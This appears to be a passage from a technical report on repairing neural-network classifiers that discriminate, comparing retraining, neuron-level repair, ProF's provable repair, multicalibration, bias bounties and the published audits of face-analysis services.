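Retraining cannot guarantee that a network will treat two matching people alike, even if both are in the new training data. Training lowers the average error over the whole file, and one pair barely affects that average. Suppose a network scores a man at 0.1 and a matching woman at −0.1, and an engineer adds both with the label "approve". The usual error for an applicant labeled "approve" with score s is ln(1 + e^−s), so raising the woman's score to 0.1 would reverse her decision but lower her error only from 0.744 to 0.644. In a file of 30,000 records, that would lower the average by about three millionths, and training will not make the change if it would raise the total error on other records by more than it lowers hers.

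In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) contrast this with ordinary software, where a programmer can be reasonably certain that a correction has removed a bug. Ma and colleagues add that a pair covers only two versions of a person. If the protected attribute is age, there are dozens of other versions, and the network may still treat one of them differently. In one of their tests on German Credit, changing the sex altered the network's label for three of the 100 records chosen for the repair, and for seven of them after fine-tuning with flipped copies.

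### Repairing individual neurons

Some methods identify the neurons, the arithmetic units in a trained network's layers, that contribute most to the discrimination. Sun and Sun built one called CARE. It holds a neuron at a fixed value, runs the network on many pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, and averages the difference between the two outputs. It repeats this for every neuron and selects the 10% that most influence the difference.

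CARE then searches for better weights for those neurons with particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate sets of weights move through the range of possible values, each drawn towards the best set it has found and the best that any candidate has found. CARE prefers candidates with a low value of

(1 − α) × share of discriminatory instances + α × (1 − accuracy),

where α sets the importance of accuracy. In a Census Income network with 139 neurons, CARE adjusted 13. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell from 1.3 points to 0.7, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. Few organisations would accept that exchange, and Sun and colleagues say they chose the strict target of 1 point only for illustration.

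Across three tabular networks, CARE reduced the gap by 61.9% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. But all the features in the test inputs were assumed to be independent. If postcode is unrelated to race in those inputs, a network that uses postcode as a proxy for race shows no racial gap.

Li, Cao and colleagues, in *RUNNER*, aim at gaps between groups. For a neuron with weights w, they estimate how much the gap would change without it as

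(rate of change of the gap with w × w)².

RUNNER then retrains the network with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average values at the highest-scoring neurons. Because retraining changes all the weights and can create new unfair neurons, RUNNER repeats the diagnosis in every round. On COMPAS, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 17.4 points to 0.6, while accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.9%.

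RUNNER did much worse on Law School when the target was equalised odds, measured as the sum of the gaps between the groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates. That sum fell from 2.4 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 67.1%. By one measure, the network ranked the students about as well as before, so the repair probably moved the cut-off between "pass" and "fail" to a bad place.

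Other repairs in the same comparison widened the gaps they were meant to close. Sampling records from small groups more often raised the equalised-odds measure on Adult from 9.6 to 14.1 points. FairNeuron, an earlier method that also looks for responsible neurons, raised the measure from 34.3 to 44.2 points on a credit dataset.

*NeuFair* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) leaves the weights unchanged and switches off selected neurons whenever the network makes a prediction. There are too many combinations of neurons to try them all, so NeuFair uses a randomised search that balances fairness against accuracy.

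The same approach can work on images. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) sorts a set of repair examples by group and by whether the network classifies them correctly. It looks for weights that strongly affect both the network's error and its output, focusing on the misclassified examples, and adjusts those weights by particle swarm search. The user chooses which group fairness measure the search should improve. Openja and colleagues report better fairness than existing methods, with accuracy preserved, on four face datasets and four tabular ones. An engineer still needs to know the group of each person pictured. Like CARE, FairFLRep returns the best weights its search finds, with no proof that they remove the discrimination.

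### Training pairs to give similar outputs

Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, repair a network without looking for responsible neurons. Their method, GRFT, adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

total error = classification error + λ × Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|.

Here f is the network's output, x is a real training record, x′ is the same record with different protected attributes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network gives a man a 62% chance of good credit and an otherwise identical woman 48%, the pair adds a penalty of 0.14λ. The engineer doesn't have to choose a label for x′ or search for discriminatory instances first. Garg and colleagues used a similar penalty for comments with swapped identity terms.

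GRFT also includes a search tool, which Quan and colleagues used to test networks repaired in different ways. The table gives averages over five datasets.

| Repair | Discriminatory instances found | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 305,820 | 80.4% |
| CARE | 196,784 | 79.5% |
| Retraining on instances found by EIDIG | 147,134 | 79.9% |
| Retraining with flipped copies of the training data | 7,217 | 79.1% |
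| GRFT's penalty | 2,851 | 79.8% |

The comparison favours GRFT, because it searches for pairs with very different outputs and its repair penalises that difference. But the five other search tools also found fewer instances after GRFT's repair than after flipping. Flipping needs no search, yet it did far better than retraining on discovered instances.

Some repairs made the networks worse here too. Retraining on discovered instances raised the average count on COMPAS from 372 to 928. Multitask learning, which trains a network to perform its task while preventing a second classifier from predicting the protected attribute, roughly doubled the count on Law School to 1.1 million. On COMPAS and German Credit, it produced networks that gave everyone the same answer.

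Later changes to a network's weights can also undo a repair. Engineers often quantise a network, or round its weights, so that it can run on a phone or other small device. In German Credit networks repaired by flipping, full quantisation raised the number of instances for sex and age combined from 9,701 to 29,808. The count changed less on other datasets, and it fell for race on Law School. If a repair leaves two matching people only just on the same side of the cut-off, a small change to the weights can put them on opposite sides again.

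### Bounds on everyone similar to one person

ProF, the method of Ma and colleagues, provides a guarantee by reasoning at once about everyone similar to a repair input x, a set they call S(x). Under the strict definition of similarity, these people share all of x's unprotected features and may have any protected attributes. ProF changes the network until it can prove that everyone in S(x) gets the same label.

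The proof uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values that each neuron could take. Ma and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has two hidden neurons. The protected attribute x₁ can range from 0 to 8, and an unprotected feature x₂ from −1 to 1. Each hidden neuron computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Quantity | Calculation | Lowest | Highest |
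| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sum, z₁ | x₁ + 6x₂ | −6 | 14 |
| Second sum, z₂ | x₁ − 6x₂ | −6 | 14 |
| First neuron, h₁ | z₁, or 0 if z₁ is negative | 0 | 14 |
| Second neuron, h₂ | z₂, or 0 if z₂ is negative | 0 | 14 |
| Output, y | 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ | −1.8 | 1 |

A neuron with a negative weight lowers the output most when its value is highest, so the lowest output is 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. If the whole output interval were on one side of zero, everyone in the set would get the same label. This interval includes zero, so the network might discriminate. It does, because when x₂ = 0, a person with x₁ = 4 scores 0.2 and gets the positive label, while an otherwise identical person with x₁ = 8 scores −0.6 and doesn't.

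The bounds are safe but too wide. No input produces −1.8, because h₁ reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. The lowest possible output is −0.6.

### Tightening the bounds and changing the last layer

ProF first adjusts the layers before the last one. For each repair input, it adds up the widths of the intervals that feed into the last layer and divides the sum by its original value. In the example, the original sum is 14 + 14 = 28. If training narrowed both intervals to between 0 and 7, the ratio would be 0.5 and the output would lie between −0.4 and 1. If it narrowed them to between 0 and 4, the output would lie between 0.2 and 1, and everyone in the set would get the positive label.

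ProF makes 200 small changes to the weights to reduce the average of this ratio plus the ordinary classification error on a small sample of training records. A ratio of zero would mean the last layer receives the same values for everyone in the set. But a fixed number of training steps may not reduce the ratio enough for the proof, so ProF then changes the last layer by solving a constraint problem.

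The problem is to find the smallest total change to the last layer's weights and constant term such that, for every repair input,

lowest possible output ≥ 0, or highest possible output < 0.

With the intervals in the table, the solution changes both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036. The lowest output is then 1 − 28 × 0.036, which is exactly zero if the weights are not rounded.

ProF can make a smaller change by using symbolic bounds, which keep each neuron's limit as a formula in the inputs. In the example,

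h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

When ProF adds the two limits, x₂ cancels out, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.4 × 8 + 8.4 = 19.6. This is closer to the true maximum of 16 than the 28 that the separate intervals gave. The weights now only have to move to about −0.051, so the network keeps more of its original behaviour.

The problem is hard to solve partly because the unknown weights multiply neuron values that are also unknown. ProF therefore replaces the search for the lowest output with an equivalent problem, its dual, which doesn't contain the neuron values. The "or" in the constraint is the second difficulty, and it requires a yes-or-no variable for each repair input to record which side of zero that input's set will fall on. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard software can solve.

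Ma and colleagues prove that any solution makes the network consistent on every repair input's set. The bounds contain all the values that real people produce, so if the output keeps the same sign throughout the bounds, it also does so for those people. They also prove that the best solution with symbolic bounds never needs a larger change than the best one with plain intervals.

A solution always exists, because setting every weight in the last layer to zero gives everyone the same answer. So the guarantee means little on its own, and the repaired network's accuracy matters as much as the proof. The constraint also doesn't use the recorded outcomes. ProF may approve both a man and a matching woman or refuse both, depending on which needs less change overall, so it doesn't prevent levelling down.

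### How ProF compares with other repairs

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing in nine settings, each pairing one dataset with one protected attribute. Each setting had 100 repair inputs, drawn at random from the training data. All the methods also received 100 to 500 training records to help preserve accuracy.

| Method | Repair inputs still discriminatory, of 900 | Discriminatory instances, full dataset | Discriminatory instances, random inputs | Accuracy lost, points | Time per repair |
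| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 83 | 10.56% | 4.79% | None | None |
| Flipping | 32 | 4.13% | 1.90% | 1.81 | About 1 second |
| CARE | 30 | 4.54% | 3.49% | 2.37 | 244 seconds |
| GRFT | 25 | 3.02% | 1.31% | 3.32 | About 1 second |
| ProF | 0 | 0.43% | 0.33% | 2.27 | 18 seconds |

The nine starting figures for the full datasets actually average 10.06%, which hardly affects the comparison. ProF was the only method that removed all the discrimination from the repair inputs, and it also did best on other records. Most of the original discrimination concerned age on COMPAS and Adult, so those two settings dominate the averages. GRFT beat ProF for race on Adult, where it left 0.64% of the records discriminatory and ProF left 1.48%.

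Flipping increased the share of discriminatory instances in the full dataset in three settings: from 2.74% to 2.95% for sex on Adult, from 4.15% to 5.56% for race on Adult, and from 2.60% to 4.30% for sex on German Credit. CARE also increased the share in three settings, including sex on COMPAS (from 1.80% to 3.19%).

These results seem to contradict Quan and colleagues, who reported that flipping removed about 98% of the instances their search could find. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Quan and colleagues retrained on flipped copies of the whole training file, while Ma and colleagues seem to have fine-tuned on a few hundred records. ProF's advantage is therefore clearest for an engineer with little data. Someone with the full training file might do nearly as well by flipping, though without a guarantee.

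ProF's results on German Credit need particular caution. ProF left no discriminatory instances for either sex or age, and accuracy was 69.67% in both cases. But about 70% of the borrowers in that dataset are good risks, so a network that called everyone a good risk would score about the same. Ma and colleagues don't give F1 scores, which would show whether the repaired networks still identify bad risks. Results on the other datasets look better. On Adult, for example, ProF kept accuracy above 82%, while always giving the most common answer would be right about 76% of the time.

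Changing two protected attributes together makes the task harder because each person then has more versions that must get the same label. Across seven such settings, the share of discriminatory instances in the full dataset fell from 26.26% to 8.74% with flipping, 9.46% with GRFT and 1.85% with ProF.

Ma and colleagues also tried the looser definition of similarity, which allows, for example, two similar people in Adult to differ by one hour in their working week. ProF reduced the average share from 6.68% to 0.52%. Flipping reduced it only to 4.53%, and slightly more of the repair inputs were discriminatory after the repair than before. Flipped copies keep the same working hours, so they don't teach the network to ignore small differences in them.

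Finally, Ma and colleagues ran four search tools, including ADF and EIDIG, on the networks before and after repair. On average, the tools found 84% to 95% fewer discriminatory instances after ProF. The largest average reduction from any other method was GRFT's 63%. In the worst case, one tool found nearly six times as many discriminatory instances for sex on German Credit after repair by flipping as it had before.

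### What does the guarantee cover?

The guarantee covers the repair inputs and everyone similar to them under the chosen definition. On Adult, these are 100 of the 48,842 records and their altered versions. In experiments, ProF also reduced discrimination against other people, but the proof does not cover them. For race on Adult, discrimination remained for 1.48% of the records, or about 720 people, and one search tool still found 74% as many discriminatory instances as before the repair.

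Adding more repair inputs would extend the guarantee, but each one adds another yes-or-no variable, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The extra inputs would also restrict the network further, which could require a larger change to its weights.

The guarantee also doesn't cover proxies or group rates. If a lender's network decides by postcode and ignores race, ProF has nothing to repair. The looser definition of similarity doesn't solve this, because it allows only small differences in chosen features, so two applicants from different districts may not count as similar.

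The proof also holds only for the exact weights that ProF returns. The solver may leave the lowest possible output at or just above zero, so quantising the network or training it further could break the guarantee. An engineer would have to check the bounds again after any such change.

Ma and colleagues argue that ProF could work on larger networks, since it needs only the last layer to be linear and the number of yes-or-no variables doesn't depend on the network's size. But they tested it only on classifiers for tabular data. A large language model would also need a different definition of similarity, because a prompt has no list of numerical features with fixed ranges.

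### Cost and access

Li and colleagues trained their networks from scratch in 8 to 29 seconds, about as long as ProF takes to repair one. For networks this small, the computing resources needed for retraining are therefore a weak reason to repair a network directly, though Ma and colleagues give them as one. Searching for discriminatory instances can take much longer than training or repair. In Quan and colleagues' experiments, EIDIG's full search took over three hours per network on average, while GRFT's took about a minute.

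ProF has a greater advantage when an organisation has the network but not its training data, because ProF needs only 100 repair inputs and a few hundred labelled records. But ProF, like CARE, RUNNER and FairFLRep, must be able to read and change the network's weights.

An organisation that can only send records to a bought model and read the answers can't use any of these repairs, but it can still check each decision before acting on it. For sex and race as Census Income records them, it would run ten versions of each person's record and send the case to a human reviewer if the answers differ. This check covers every applicant, including those whom Remi's blocking rules would miss, but the reviewer has to decide the cases it flags.

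## What is the general case for repairing models in response to fairness tests?

A fairness test can show a lender which applicants its model treats unfairly, so the lender can target the repair. A lender that only suspects its model is unfair can rebalance its data or add a general penalty for unequal treatment, and hope that the right people benefit. If a test shows that the network underestimates how often self-employed women repay their loans, the lender can collect more of their records, check the labels on the ones it has, or correct their scores directly. It can also run the test on every later version to check whether the problem has returned.

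Programmers repair ordinary bugs in response to tests. In their survey, Chen, Zhang and colleagues define a "fairness bug" as any imperfection that makes a system's behaviour differ from the fairness conditions it should meet, and they expect tests to guide the repair of these bugs also.

### Where the comparison with debugging breaks down

When a payroll program miscalculates overtime, a programmer can fix the faulty line, and most of the program works as before. A neural network has no separate line of code that handles, for example, self-employed women. Retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for everybody, so it can change decisions about people the test didn't cover. In the experiments on the Bank Marketing dataset, retraining left all eight networks close to useless. Engineers therefore have to rerun every test after a repair, including those the old model passed.

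The payroll program also has a correct output, which the employment contract determines. A failed fairness test often doesn't establish what the correct output would be, so engineers first have to choose among conflicting definitions of fairness.

It is also harder to reuse the test to check a repaired network than to check repaired software. If the payroll program passes the overtime test it once failed, the bug is gone. But a retrained network may pass because it has learned the test's own cases, so the engineer needs separate records to check the repair.

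### When does more data help?

The right repair depends on why the model does worse for a group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is extra error that arises because the chosen type of model can't represent the real pattern, as when a straight line has to fit a curve.
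- **Variance** is extra error that depends on which records happened to be in the training file. It tends to be large for groups with few records.

With N, B and V for the three parts and 0 and 1 for the two groups, the gap in error is

gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |.

The following invented figures show how a lender could use the split.

| Part of the error | Men | Women | Difference, points | What would reduce it |
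| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 10% | 11% | 1 | More informative features |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 1% | 7% | 6 | More records of women |
| Total | 13% | 21% | 8 | |

This lender should collect more records of women. With its current data, the easiest way to make the two error rates match would be to make more mistakes about men. When the gap comes from noise, new records of the same kind won't close it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that a model can then equalise the groups' errors only if it gets additional information or does worse than the best possible model.

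They tried this on Adult with a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model misses) by 40%. They then extrapolated to an unlimited number of records and estimated that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain. The false positive gap in their main experiment was already about 8 points (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), so more census records of the same kind would barely reduce it.

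Better features might narrow the gap in errors between women and men. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest dividing the managerial category more finely, since "manager" may predict a man's salary better than a woman's, but they didn't test this.

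In their second study, a model predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for them were very different. White patients were by far the largest group and still didn't have the lowest error rate, so group size can't be the whole explanation. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital could use a result like that to decide whose records to collect or what else to measure.

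An engineer can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples of the data. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because they are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, is typically unavailable. A practical substitute is to train on larger and larger portions of the data and see whether the group's error is still falling.

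"More data" here means more real people with known outcomes, not copies that carry the network's own labels, as TestSGD's do.

### Why repeated repair comes to an end

If repairing a model for one group can harm another, an engineer might never finish making repairs. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) study a repair process that must eventually end. The model predicts a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay. The tester looks for a group whose predictions are too high or too low on average, shifts all of that group's predictions by the average error, and repeats the search.

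The reason it has to stop is a short piece of algebra. Let y be a person's outcome (1 if they repay, 0 if they don't), let x be the prediction, and let a be the average of y − x within the group. After the repair, each prediction is x + a, and the group's mean squared error is

mean of (y − x − a)² = mean of (y − x)² − 2a × a + a² = mean of (y − x)² − a².

If the group makes up a share g of the population, and nobody else's prediction changes, the mean squared error for the whole population falls by

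g × a².

A shift may push some predictions above 1 or below 0. The tester then moves them back to the limit, which brings them closer to every possible outcome, so the fall is at least g × a².

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants. The model gives its members a 50% chance of repaying on average, but 70% of them repay. Correcting this average error of 0.2 lowers the overall mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Suppose the mean squared error starts at 0.20, and the lender repairs only groups with at least 5% of the applicants and an average error of at least 0.1. Each repair then lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. Since the mean squared error can't fall below zero, the lender can make at most 0.20/0.0005 = 400 repairs. If 0.15 of the 0.20 comes from noise that repairs can't remove, the maximum is 100.

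In practice the lender estimates a from a sample. If the estimate is wrong by e, the fall is g × (a² − e²). The repair still helps as long as the error in the estimate is smaller than the error it corrects. This is a good reason not to make repairs for very small groups, whose estimates tend to be less accurate.

When groups overlap, a later repair may partly undo an earlier one. In this invented example, the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The last row compares the predictions with the true repayment rates, so it leaves out noise.

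| Applicants | Actually repay | Original prediction | After correcting women | After correcting group B | After correcting women again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men in group A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Men in group B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Women in group A | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Women in group B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.0150 | 0.0138 |

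Correcting group B makes the predictions for women 5 points too high on average, although the lender had just corrected them. But the overall error falls at every step, so this cycle can't continue indefinitely. If the lender tests only women and group B, the predictions settle at about 63% for women in group A and 77% for women in group B. Both tests then pass, but the predictions for women in group B are still 13 points too low. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the groups on the tester's list. Testing women in group B as their own group at the start would have removed the whole error in one repair, since 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04.

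Getting a group's average right is also a weak requirement. Suppose every member of a group has a 50% chance of repaying, and the model predicts 0% for half of them and 100% for the other half. The average is correct, but people with the same risk get opposite predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore ask for multicalibration, which requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group on the list. The repair is the same as before, but applied to members of a group who share roughly the same prediction.

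Starting from any model, a tester can provably reach multicalibration, meaning calibrated predictions within each of many groups, with almost no increase in squared error. If the repair changes the predictions a lot, they become more accurate. The number of labelled records needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as the permitted error shrinks. Halving the permitted error multiplies the proven bound on the number of records by about 45, and halving the minimum group size multiplies it by almost 3.

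Searching for an unfairly treated subgroup can take a long time. Kearns and colleagues prove that, even for simple kinds of group, this search is as hard as a learning problem that no fast method always solves. Standard learning methods often handle that problem on real data, so they can often find the subgroup too.

### Correcting errors does not equalise rates

The procedure needs the true outcomes. If a lender's file records only what its loan officers decided, the repairs make the model imitate the officers more closely in every group.

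The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also stops once the predictions are accurate, even if the groups' rates are far apart. They defend this with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. They argue that a genetics company shouldn't lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to match everybody else's, but should examine both populations carefully so that it doesn't base a prediction on ancestry alone. They accept that preferential treatment may be right where past discrimination has lowered a group's incomes, but their method doesn't provide it.

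Kearns and colleagues try to equalise false positive rates across subgroups, which reduces accuracy on their data. They set up training as a game between an auditor and a learner. The auditor penalises the largest gap in false positive rates, weighted by the subgroup's size, and the learner picks the classifier that does best under the penalties. Each responds to the other's average past behaviour. The result is a mixture of classifiers, and the program draws one at random for each decision.

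They tested this on the Crime dataset, using 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. Calling every community low-crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The game produced a range of classifiers, from one with 21% error and no measured unfairness to one with 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025. Because of the weighting, 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap for a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data. Error and unfairness fluctuated at first, and most runs took at least 6,000 rounds to settle. All the figures come from the training data, so results for new communities could be worse.

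### Repairing a model without retraining it

Group corrections avoid the main weakness in the comparison with debugging because they change a model's answers only where the tester has found a problem. An organisation can also apply them to a model it has bought. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes a program that uses a small set of labelled cases to train a simple auditing model, such as a small decision tree, to predict where the bought model's outputs are too high or too low. The program adjusts those outputs and repeats the audit until it finds no substantial errors.

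The auditing program searches the cases with positive and negative predictions separately as well as together, which helps to protect groups that the model already handles well. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" property, which means that if the original model has a low error on a group the program can identify, the repair can't raise that error much. They tested the method on income prediction, gender detection in photographs and a partly simulated medical task. Accuracy improved for the minority groups even though the program had no column for race or sex, because it needed only features that correlate with them.

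For photographs, the auditor worked better with numerical descriptions of the images from a separate network than with the tested network's own internal numbers. If a network doesn't detect some difference between faces, its internal numbers may lack the information needed to find its mistakes.

The guarantee of accuracy is weak for small groups. For a group with a share γ of the population, the error rate is at most

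2(α + τ)/γ,

where α is the bias the audit permits and τ measures how badly the best of the auditor's available rules matches the true labels in the group. If both are 0.01, the limit is 10% for a group that makes up 40% of the population, but 80% for a group that makes up 5%.

#### Paying outsiders to find the problems

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. A bias bounty pays them for finding unfairness in a model. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a version in which participants submit a group and a second model that does better on that group than the original. Requiring a second model distinguishes groups that the company has neglected from groups that are hard for anyone to predict, such as photographs of covered faces.

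The company checks the submission on records it has held back. If the group's share of the population times the improvement in its error rate exceeds a threshold, the company uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else. Each accepted submission lowers the overall error by exactly that product, so this process has to end too. With a starting error of 28% and a threshold of 0.1 percentage points, the company can accept at most 280 submissions. If it pays in proportion to the improvement, it also knows the most it could owe.

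A new submission can still harm a group that an earlier one helped, if the two groups overlap. After each update, the company checks the earlier groups and, if the model's predictions have become worse for one of them, uses an earlier version of the model for its members. Globus-Harris and colleagues often needed this step in experiments on American census data. The step doesn't protect a group that nobody has submitted yet. When they predicted incomes in Oregon, updates for young and middle-aged people noticeably raised the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who were submitted later.

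They also ran a trial with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams lowered the error from 27.96% to 16.68% in 15 updates. But the first two updates, one for men and one for women, covered the whole population and brought the error down to 16.98%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from replacing a weak starting model for everybody, and the other 13 updates together lowered the error by only 0.3 points. The last update seems to apply to about 25 people in the test records, for whom the number of mistakes fell from 14 to 8. The students saw the test result of every submission, so a gain that small could easily be luck.

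The formal version guards against such luck by telling participants only whether the company accepted their submission. But its guarantee requires about 690 million labelled records to judge 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence, at a threshold of one percentage point of overall error. A more refined method would need about a tenth of that. A real bounty would have to rely on the procedure working better than its worst case.

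Globus-Harris and colleagues also stress that bounties can't repair a dataset that leaves out typical members of a group or lacks the features that matter for them. But if many participants try and fail to improve a group's results, the company has some evidence that it needs better data.

Bounties also depend on what the company does with the findings. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes the concern that companies that run their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the feedback. The overview includes a proposal for the affected communities to own the programmes.

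### What happened when auditors published their results?

Companies have sometimes acted on tests they didn't commission. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that label a photographed face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three services were around 90% accurate overall, but Kim and colleagues note that accuracy was up to 34 percentage points lower for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men.

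Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit | Lighter-skinned men, second audit | All faces, second audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
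| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The three audited companies improved most for the group with the highest error rate. They did this without making their systems much worse for lighter-skinned men, for whom error rates stayed below 1%. The companies left out of the first audit still made many more mistakes about darker-skinned women than Microsoft or Megvii did.

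Publicity is a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving as well. The second audit reused the first one's photographs, so a company could have tuned its product to them. IBM had reported an error of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar collection of its own, far below the 17% the outside auditors found.

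The companies said little about how they made the repairs. Microsoft reported that it had expanded its training and test data, collected new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM mentioned broader training data and a new underlying model. Both accounts fit Chen, Johansson and Sontag's argument for collecting data, but neither company published an experiment that separates the effect of the data from the effect of changes to the model. Collecting new photographs of real people is also a different repair from retraining on altered copies of old records.

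Later tests found large differences elsewhere in the industry. In 2019, the American standards agency NIST examined 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. For many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others. Most had high rates of false matches for East Asian faces, but some programs from China did not, which suggests that the training data matters here too. Some companies withdrew their products instead of repairing them further. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that predicts gender.

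### What stops teams from doing this?

Teams often lack a repeatable test. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a South American software company about four projects, including a sign-language translator and a face-recognition system. Most of the testing was improvised. On one project, the team varied the shirts, positions and hands in its images to see how the model's output changed. Others generated artificial examples of people missing from their data, or adjusted the model after each round of user feedback.

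The interviewees described five main obstacles: too little data on some groups, too little time, few suitable tools or measures, colleagues without the relevant knowledge, and models whose behaviour they couldn't explain. One spoke of "great pressure to deliver quick results". Another pointed out that overall accuracy can hide poor performance when the data is unbalanced. Several said they had not thoroughly checked how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting.

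Data scientists and programmers did most of the work, and the company's professional testers had only a small part in it. This matters to the argument from debugging because testers would normally keep old tests and rerun them. The teams also rarely used tools published by researchers. De Souza Santos and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that such tools are hard to learn, poorly documented and often unmaintained.

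The interviews were short and all at one company. The researchers used a language model to pick out the relevant passages, then checked a fifth of the extracts by hand. The study can identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. None of the five obstacles gives reason to think that repair wouldn't work, but they mean that a method requiring complete data, a column for race and a few spare weeks will be used in few real projects.

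The column for race can also raise a legal problem. European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must limit access to the sensitive data and keep it from other parties. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package, in force since July 2026, extended the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build them, but kept the strict necessity requirement. An organisation must still delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first. This protects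 the people in the file but makes it harder to run the same test on the next version of the model.
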